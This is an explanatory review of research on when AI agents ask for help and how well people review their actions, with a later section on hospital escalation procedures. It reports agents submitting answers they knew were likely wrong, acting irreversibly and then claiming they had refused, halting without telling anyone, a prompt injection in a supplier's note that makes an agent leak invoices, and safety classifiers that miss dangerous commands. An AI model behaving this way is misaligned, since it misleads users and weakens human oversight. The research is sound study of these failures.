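| Model | Type of task | All information given | Had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% |
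| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged only one question per database task, although a typical task had four gaps. More than half of its questions were relevant, so its main problem was failing to notice gaps. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.7 questions, but only about a quarter matched a gap.

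Claude Opus 4.6 did not always ask for help when it noticed a problem. An AI judge found 20 database runs in which the model pursued the wrong goal or made something up, even though it could ask for help. In eight of them, the model had evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway.

The steep drop in solved tasks is partly due to the scoring, which requires an agent to resolve every gap in a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. In ordinary work, an answer with one wrong assumption might still be useful after a correction.

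### Training and instructing agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received 0.3 points for each question that matched a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. An agent that asked five questions and found three of four gaps would score 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45, while one that asked nothing would score zero.

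These rewards reflect a judgement about how much interruptions matter. In a task with four gaps, finding another one adds 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. A busy manager might prefer fewer questions than this threshold encourages.

After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and solved more of the 30 tasks set aside for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less. This suggests the model learned something more general than which details database tasks usually lack. However, the method needs a list of the gaps, which researchers have only because they created the gaps themselves.

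Instructions can also change how often an agent asks, but the effect depends on the product. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding tools on the same kind of task. Stricter instructions and an added tool for asking questions raised the share of tasks solved from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex responded strongly to a warning that it would fail if it did not ask, while forbidding Claude Code to infer missing requirements from the existing code helped it more.

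### Newer models

The models in the HiL-Bench paper are no longer the best available. In early December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page gave Meta's Muse Wonder 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 77.3%. The scores are unlabelled but appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. If so, these leading models, which have to ask for missing information, do about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the paper when it had all the information from the start.

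The size of the improvement is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% in the ranking but 24% in the paper, so the test or the way it is run may have changed. Developers could also have trained on the two-thirds of the tasks that are public, or on similar ones. Still, GPT-5.3 Codex remains at 4.3% in the ranking, so its gap with the leaders is far too large for a general change in the test to explain.

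Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 35.3% and its predecessor 41.7%, though the margins of error overlap. A company that updates its agent's model would need to test again whether the agent asks for help when it should.

### Stopping before an action

Asking a question helps only if the agent asks before it does damage. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and should refuse or ask for clarification on the other, in which the researchers changed a single element. For example, a file might give its version as 2024 while the official register gives 2025.

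An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back in only 59.1% of the others.

Failing to notice the problem explains only some of the failures. In some tasks, the warning appeared only during the task, for instance in a reply from another program. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning and carried on.

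The agents were also no more careful with actions that would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. This supports *SARC*'s advice to enforce strict limits outside the agent, since a model may not handle irreversible actions differently.

In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it carried out the action, then either asked for clarification too late or said it had refused. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A customer who read only the final message might not realise that the original booking was gone. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent did nothing harmful but did not say that it had stopped, so nobody would have known to step in.

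Liu and colleagues generated the tasks and their simulated environments automatically. Three people checked 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94% of them well designed. But the agents attempted each task only once, and none of the 17 models is among today's leading models, so the scores are better evidence of how agents fail than of how often current agents fail.

### When different wording changes the verdict

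Agents could also escalate when their answer depends on details that should not matter. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested this with invented job interviews. A language model wrote each answer in three styles, and a separate step checked whether all three gave the same evidence of the candidate's ability. If they did, the system made a recommendation only when all three versions got the same clear verdict. Otherwise it deferred all three.

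In a first round of 216 answers, this rule deferred 26 recommendations that the system would otherwise have made, because their verdicts were unstable. Eleven of the 26 (42%) disagreed with the reference verdicts, compared with 13.5% of all recommendations before the rule was applied.

The second round was less encouraging because the rule deferred another 11 recommendations, ten of which had agreed with the reference. Those ten came from five groups in which two versions of an answer led to "advance" and the third to "defer". A rule that deferred only when two versions led to opposite verdicts would have kept all ten, but it would need testing on new cases, since it is easy to design a rule that fits known results.

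The reference verdicts came mostly from AI annotations, so agreeing with them does not prove that a recommendation was right. The rule also needs several versions of each answer, which real candidates do not provide, and it cannot catch a mistake that the system makes in all of them.

### Answers from real people

The simulated person in HiL-Bench always has the exact answer and gives it whenever the question matches. Pathak and Krishna used a less reliable one, which named the right cause of the robot's failure 80% of the time, gave an unhelpful reply 15% of the time, and named a wrong cause 5% of the time. Four models did no better alone than always guessing the most common cause, but they were right 70% to 81% of the time when they asked.

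Those answers used the same words as the robot's list of possible causes. When the researchers replaced the answers with everyday remarks such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another. Two other models did about as well as before. So an agent can ask at the right time and still fail because it misunderstands the reply.

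Sometimes an agent can find the information it needs without asking a person. A simple program could identify the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from the robot's force sensors, but only about 55% of the time from camera images. When Pathak and Krishna gave the models the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause, though none came close to 99%. HiL-Bench cannot test whether an agent chooses well between asking and looking further, because only its simulated person has the missing information.

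These experiments also set the penalty for asking a question in advance or leave it out, so they don't account for the backlogs in Wang and Rachev's model. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that when several agents put their questions to the same person, the best question to answer first can depend on all the others waiting.

A robot could instead learn from experience when an interruption is worthwhile. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot's alerts on records of when human help had been useful. In real-time missions with human supervisors, the robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. Novices got better support, and experts performed as well as before. This method doesn't require anyone to assign a penalty to each question, but it needs records of earlier interventions, which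 a newly deployed system lacks.

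## How well people review the decisions passed to them

An agent can ask for approval at the right moment and still get a careless answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people stop a coding agent from doing something dangerous.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers approve or reject commands while working on an artificial coding project. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

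They blocked the dangerous command in 13.6% of cases. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (here, a program that decides whether to allow or block an action) replaces the human reviewer. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If a person as attentive as these testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the share of blocked commands would have risen from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

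Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but testers already missed about 83% early on, before they had much reason to be tired. Turan's simulated reviewer, by contrast, catches everything at first. The drop also compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 requests may simply have been the fastest to click.

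The 13.6% may not hold in ordinary work. The testers had no stake in the project, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own database. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. It gave no false-alarm rate for this experiment, though a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

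An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports both kinds of error. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic advises against substituting auto mode for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

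Data from real sessions give some support to the experiment's result. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that a model graded as seriously harmful and that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. These users had a real stake in the outcome, but they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

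### What people approve in daily use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone does not show that they are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9%.

The rules that users write to avoid these requests are more worrying. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

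In the 2026 paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review was a factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those 105, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the file contains.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not necessarily take the same care with its requests to approve actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command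 can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have explained it because frequent users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers.

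Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

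Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users change from gates to switches. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, instead emphasizes that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption. Not every interruption means that a user caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

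On the most complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. These figures don't measure whether it stopped at the right moments, and Claude itself classified the reasons.

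### Approving plans instead of commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap may come mostly from the type of decision rather than from how attentively people review it. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while most commands are harmless steps in an approach they have already accepted. Neither figure measures how many of the rejected items were wrong.

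Plans are probably easier for people to judge than individual commands. A user can compare a plan with what she asked for, but to judge a command she has to know what it will do on a particular computer. This suggests asking people to review aims and methods, and having software review most individual commands.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists having users approve whole plans as one way to interrupt them less often. The weakness of this approach is that users approve the plan before the agent has discovered everything relevant. As the HiL-Bench results showed, many gaps in a task become visible only during the work.

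Several permitted steps can also add up to something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

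The team asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each participant used one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
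| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain, because with only 20 people per screen the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

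Even with the short description, these volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks and participants differed, but so did the frequency of unsafe requests, and people who find a problem in every second request have a reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, as they would be in most workplaces.

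The better screens also take longer. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 actions would take more than nine hours. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible. If a person reviewed only irreversible actions, 1,000 actions would produce about eight requests, which would take less than five minutes to review. Claude made that estimate by judging each action from its context. Some reversible actions also deserve review.

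Developers' own preferences are similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

In auto mode, if the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if it has no way to ask a user. People therefore review the most troublesome sessions through manual approval, which Anthropic's testers handled badly. Users who can see why the classifier blocked the earlier actions may be more alert, but the experiment did not test this.

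### Court cases with no defence

Human review can also improve when a machine helps with the checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment for the creditor when the defendant does not respond. Defendants respond in only 6% of the Los Angeles court's debt collection cases, so court staff may be the only people who check the creditor's claim.

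The court's research attorneys have an average of about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. The team audited 188 cases that had ended in default judgments, with assistants spending an average of 14 minutes checking each case against a detailed checklist. They found that 4% of the cases should not have led to a default judgment at all, for instance because the debt was too old. The amount should have been lower in 10%, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

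The researchers then built an assistant that uses a language model to check seven requirements. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the relevant passage in the case files. In an experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant.

With help, students' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and they spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. The gains were largest when the answer was somewhere in a long file. When checking the date of the last payment and whether the claim was too old, students were right 78% of the time alone and 88% with help.

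The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used it did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, though the difference may be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly.

The conditions were better than in the real court. Students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit list of requirements, and they used the assistant for only one session. Worledge and colleagues warn that over weeks or months, users may come to rely on it too much or too little. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

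The links to the evidence may be the most useful part of the design, because they let a student who doubted a recommendation open the right page. A developer who doubts a command may have to investigate what it does.

### Automation bias and the first answer

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with AI recommendations. But good and bad reviewers can have the same agreement rate. If a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 90 times, and so does someone who accepts all ten wrong recommendations and rejects ten of the right ones.

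A stricter measure is how often people start with the right answer and switch to a wrong one after seeing the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, describes this as a way to separate automation bias from other errors. It also notes that studies have had conflicting results on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a design that can detect such switches. The researchers asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task.

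The cadets were less prone to automation bias and used the algorithm's advice more appropriately. Their training may explain this, but so may the way the academy selects students, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Kahn and colleagues also examined the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. A reviewer who learns only to be suspicious may accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice.

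The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An approval screen with one button for "yes" and a long form for "no" could therefore make even an attentive reviewer less likely to correct a wrong decision.

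Studies that ask people for their own answer first change the task they are measuring. Someone who has already chosen an answer may defend it, whereas someone who sees the machine's answer first may start from that and adjust too little, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. The West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice, so their results may not apply to an employee who opens a file already marked "refuse".

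A machine's first answer can also change what a reviewer considers important. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which judges, law students and other participants made simulated decisions about defendants. When they saw an algorithm's risk estimate, they gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. The algorithm could therefore influence them even when they disagreed with its recommendation.

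### Can human oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found three approaches to human oversight. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some let officials override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

Green argues that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies expect of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions with a token human approval. Officials who can override an algorithm often do so badly. In several parts of the US, for instance, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Policies that call for meaningful oversight often rely on explanations, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

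Green adds that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe and shifting blame to whoever was supposed to catch its errors. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the human investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green places more responsibility on those who chose to use the system.

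As an alternative, he proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. Requiring a justification would also address a problem that good reviewers cannot solve, because if a surveillance system is unjust even when accurate, catching its errors only makes the system harder to oppose.

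The default-judgment experiment is evidence against the strongest version of Green's first claim, since students caught most of the assistant's errors. Green accepts that better designs may help, such as asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. The Los Angeles team also tested its design before the court adopted it, which is close to what Green wants agencies to do, so the result does not support a rule that adds a human reviewer and assumes the review will work.

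Another objection is that a demanding approval process could delay useful systems while people keep making mistakes without them. The Los Angeles court, for example, issued faulty judgments without the new assistant. Green replies that agencies that reject an algorithm can still make other reforms. That is fair, but hiring enough attorneys to spend 14 minutes on each case would require more than three times the attorney time the court uses now.

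In its February study, Anthropic agrees with part of Green's diagnosis. It argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. It proposes focusing instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and its proposal omits the main point of Green's, which is to give the public a say in whether an agent should be used.

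### Does a right of appeal make decisions seem fairer?

People affected by a decision may care less about a reviewer they never meet than about whether they can object. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* with 267 people who read about a bank refusing a loan to a fictional applicant, Kim. The descriptions varied in whether Kim received an explanation, whether a person helped make the decision, and whether Kim could contest it.

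An employee reviewed the application if the algorithm's confidence was low, which is a form of escalation. There were also two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would decide again. In the other, a different person would make a new decision from the original information.

Explanations made people rate the information given to the loan applicant as fairer, and a right to contest the decision made them rate the procedure as fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair they rated the procedure. In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The value of an appeal did not seem to depend on whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

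Even with an appeal, participants could still give low ratings to Kim's opportunity to be heard and influence over the result. An analysis that Yurrita and colleagues had not planned in advance suggested that human oversight may even make a process seem less consistent and more biased. They also cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several appeal designs improved perceived fairness.

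Kim's story ends before any appeal, so the experiment measured the effect of having the right to appeal, not of using it. A bank that rejected every appeal could have received the same ratings. Green's concern therefore applies to appeals too, because a right that rarely changes a decision could still make people more willing to accept a bad system.

Who reviews a decision may also matter. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment on how people see different human decision-makers. Of the characteristics tested on 223 participants, only the decision-maker's profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest that person seemed. Perceived ability and honesty in turn affected how fair the decision seemed.

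## Escalation in medicine: trials and hospital records

Hospitals had escalation procedures long before software made decisions, and researchers have tested some of them on real wards, measuring deaths among other outcomes. Usually, a nurse who is worried about a patient tells the nurse in charge or a junior doctor, who may call a senior doctor. The highest level is a rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team, whose members have intensive-care skills and come to the bedside. *Successful implementation of a medical emergency team* (Tridente, Elmore and colleagues, 2015) describes one such team in the north-west of England, which assesses the patient, writes a plan for the responsible doctors to follow, and moves the patient somewhere safer if necessary.

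Each step of escalation depends on someone deciding to call the next person. A nurse may not recognise the danger, and a junior doctor may not want to wake a consultant.

### One patient on the NEWS2 score

British hospitals try to make that decision less personal with NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017. Nurses score six measurements from zero for normal values to three for the most abnormal, and add two points if the patient is receiving oxygen.

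Joan Price, an invented patient of 68, had a bowel operation yesterday and is developing an infection. The points are in brackets.

| | 8:00 | 14:00 | 18:00 | 19:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 16 (0) | 21 (2) | 22 (2) | 26 (3) |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% (0) | 95% (1) | 94% (1) | 93% (2) |
| Receiving oxygen | No (0) | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (2) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124 (0) | 116 (0) | 108 (1) | 98 (2) |
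| Pulse | 82 (0) | 94 (1) | 104 (1) | 118 (2) |
| Consciousness | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) | Alert (0) |
| Temperature | 37.2 °C (0) | 37.8 °C (0) | 38.4 °C (1) | 38.7 °C (1) |
| **Total** | **0** | **4** | **6** | **12** |

The total determines both who responds and how soon a nurse must measure again.

| Score | Next measurements | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within 12 hours | Routine care |
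| 1–4 | Within 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any single measurement | Within an hour | The patient's own medical team reviews the case |
| 5–6 | Within an hour | The nurse tells the medical team immediately, and a clinician trained in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
| 7 or more | Continuous monitoring | The nurse alerts a senior doctor, and a team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment |

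Under the separate rule for a single measurement, one very bad value requires a review even when the others are normal. If Price had suddenly become confused while everything else stayed normal, her total would have been only 3, but a doctor would still have had to review her.

At 14:00, the nurse decides. If she keeps to the longest permitted interval, she measures again at 20:00, by which time Price has passed both the urgent and emergency thresholds without anyone noticing. The score also leaves out what a relative might see, so it would add no points if Price's daughter could tell at 14:00 that her mother was not herself.

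### The MERIT trial

The largest early test of emergency teams was MERIT, which Hillman and colleagues published in 2005. They randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals, 12 to introduce a team and 11 to continue as before. Randomising individual patients would hardly have worked, because nurses who had learned when to call the team could not have set that knowledge aside when caring for patients in the control group.

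*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* reports that researchers collected data for two months, after which the hospitals with medical emergency teams spent four months educating staff and then operated the teams for six months. The control hospitals kept their existing cardiac arrest teams, and nobody publicised the study there. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Arrests and deaths counted only if the patient had no order against resuscitation.

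Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in hospitals without them. But the main outcome occurred 5.31 times per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams and 5.86 times in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that staff often did not use the procedure. In the hospitals with teams, they called the team for only about 30% of the patients who met the criteria before an unplanned admission to intensive care. The trial therefore mostly tested whether introducing a procedure changes what happens to patients, and much less whether the team is effective once it arrives.

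*Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* offers two other explanations. The hospitals differed so much that 23 were too few to detect a moderate benefit, and four months of preparation may have been too short. The paper's own study covered a single hospital that prepared for 12 months and had 48.7 team calls per 1,000 patients. Long-term deaths among its surgical patients fell. But the study counted only people having major surgery, who need emergency help more often than the average admission, so the difference in call rates overstates how much more willing its staff were to call.

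Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell across the two groups of MERIT hospitals combined. Without control hospitals, researchers might have credited the teams with the whole improvement.

### Studies before and after MERIT

Most of the favourable evidence has this weakness. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care*, a review, notes that most studies compare one period with an earlier one. In one, unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions after a hospital introduced a rapid response team. In another, cardiac arrests fell by 65%. Other studies found no benefit or a negative effect.

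*Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests* shows why such comparisons are hard to interpret. Arrests at one teaching hospital fell from 4.06 to 2.45 per 1,000 admissions during the education phase, before the team started, and fell further afterwards. Teaching nurses and doctors to recognise deterioration may have caused much of the decline, or arrests may have been falling anyway.

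A comparison with other hospitals over the same years is more convincing. A study from Montpellier, in the abstracts of the *French Intensive Care Society, International congress* (2016), followed four hospitals, only one of which introduced a team. Unexpected deaths there fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions, with no significant change in the other three. However, the team was not assigned at random, so some other change in that hospital may explain the fall.

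There is still little evidence from randomised trials. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a Cochrane review, a systematic review of all the trials on a question. Only two of the nearly 5,000 possibly relevant studies it found were usable. One was MERIT, and in the other, a 24-hour nurse-led service supporting ward staff reduced hospital deaths. The reviewers judged the evidence inconclusive. By 2021, an updated Cochrane review included four randomised trials and found low-certainty evidence that warning scores and response teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths.

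Parshuram and colleagues (2018) tested a warning score for children in a trial that randomised 21 hospitals in seven countries. They also found no reduction in deaths, although late admissions to intensive care with serious deterioration became less common. Deaths among children on ordinary wards are so uncommon that even a trial with more than 140,000 patients can miss a real effect.

The best result for an automated trigger comes from 19 hospitals in California that introduced, one after another, a program that predicts deterioration from electronic records (Escobar and colleagues, 2020). Nurses working remotely checked each alert first and phoned the hospital's response nurse if it seemed justified. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days were about 16% lower among patients whose condition triggered an alert than among patients whose condition would have triggered one before the program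 was running. The hospitals did not adopt the program in random order, so this is weaker evidence than MERIT. But the program did not depend on a busy nurse deciding to call, the step where MERIT's procedure often failed, and the remote nurses kept false alarms away from the ward.

### Teaching staff to challenge a senior

A score does not help if the senior doctor dismisses it and nobody objects. Hospitals have therefore trained staff to speak up, partly with techniques from aviation such as the two-challenge rule. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught that rule to 40 trainee anaesthetists, who then challenged senior doctors more effectively in a second simulation. The study had no comparison group, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

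Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on why and how to speak up, either before or after a simulated operation. In the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist each gave the participants a reason to object. Attending the workshop first made no significant difference to how they responded.

Changing the senior's behaviour may work better. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) had 55 medical students assist in a simulated operation with a surgeon who made a scripted mistake. Beforehand, the surgeon had encouraged some students to ask questions and discouraged the rest from doing so. Of the encouraged students, 82% spoke up about the mistake, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. Students in a simulation risk less than a nurse who has to keep working with the same surgeon, and the experiment did not measure harm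 to patients. But it suggests that an organisation that wants its reviewers to overrule a system should look first at how managers react when they do.

### Ryan's Rule and Martha's Rule

Hospital escalation procedures used to include no step that patients and relatives could take themselves. Ryan Saunders died in Queensland in 2007, shortly before his third birthday, from an infection that doctors had not recognised, although his parents had told staff he was getting worse. Under Ryan's Rule, a worried patient or relative first speaks to a nurse or doctor, then the nurse in charge. If that does not settle the concern, they phone a statewide number and ask for a clinical review, which the hospital has to arrange.

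England introduced a similar right in 2024 after the death of Martha Mills, who developed sepsis at 13 while in hospital with an injured pancreas. Her family's warnings went unanswered. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

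Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Any member of staff can ask a different team for a review. Patients and families can also ask for one. Hill Dickinson's *The implementation of Martha's Rule*, a law firm's guide, lists six national standards, including prompt reviews by independent clinicians, and notes that the rule is now part of the standard NHS contract. According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule* page, all acute hospitals should offer it to inpatients at some point in 2026/27, but until then some may offer it only on certain wards.

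NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures, covering 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026.

| Who called | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |

Staff calls were twice as likely as family calls to identify real deterioration, but families called so much more often that they made 65% of the calls that identified it. More than a third of the other calls still raised a clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication.

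Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to what NHS England classes as transfers of care and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. In the remaining 1,832, the reviewers gave advice but changed nothing. The Department of Health and Social Care reported more than 600 transfers and more than 2,100 other changes by the end of April. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July and more than 19,000 altogether.

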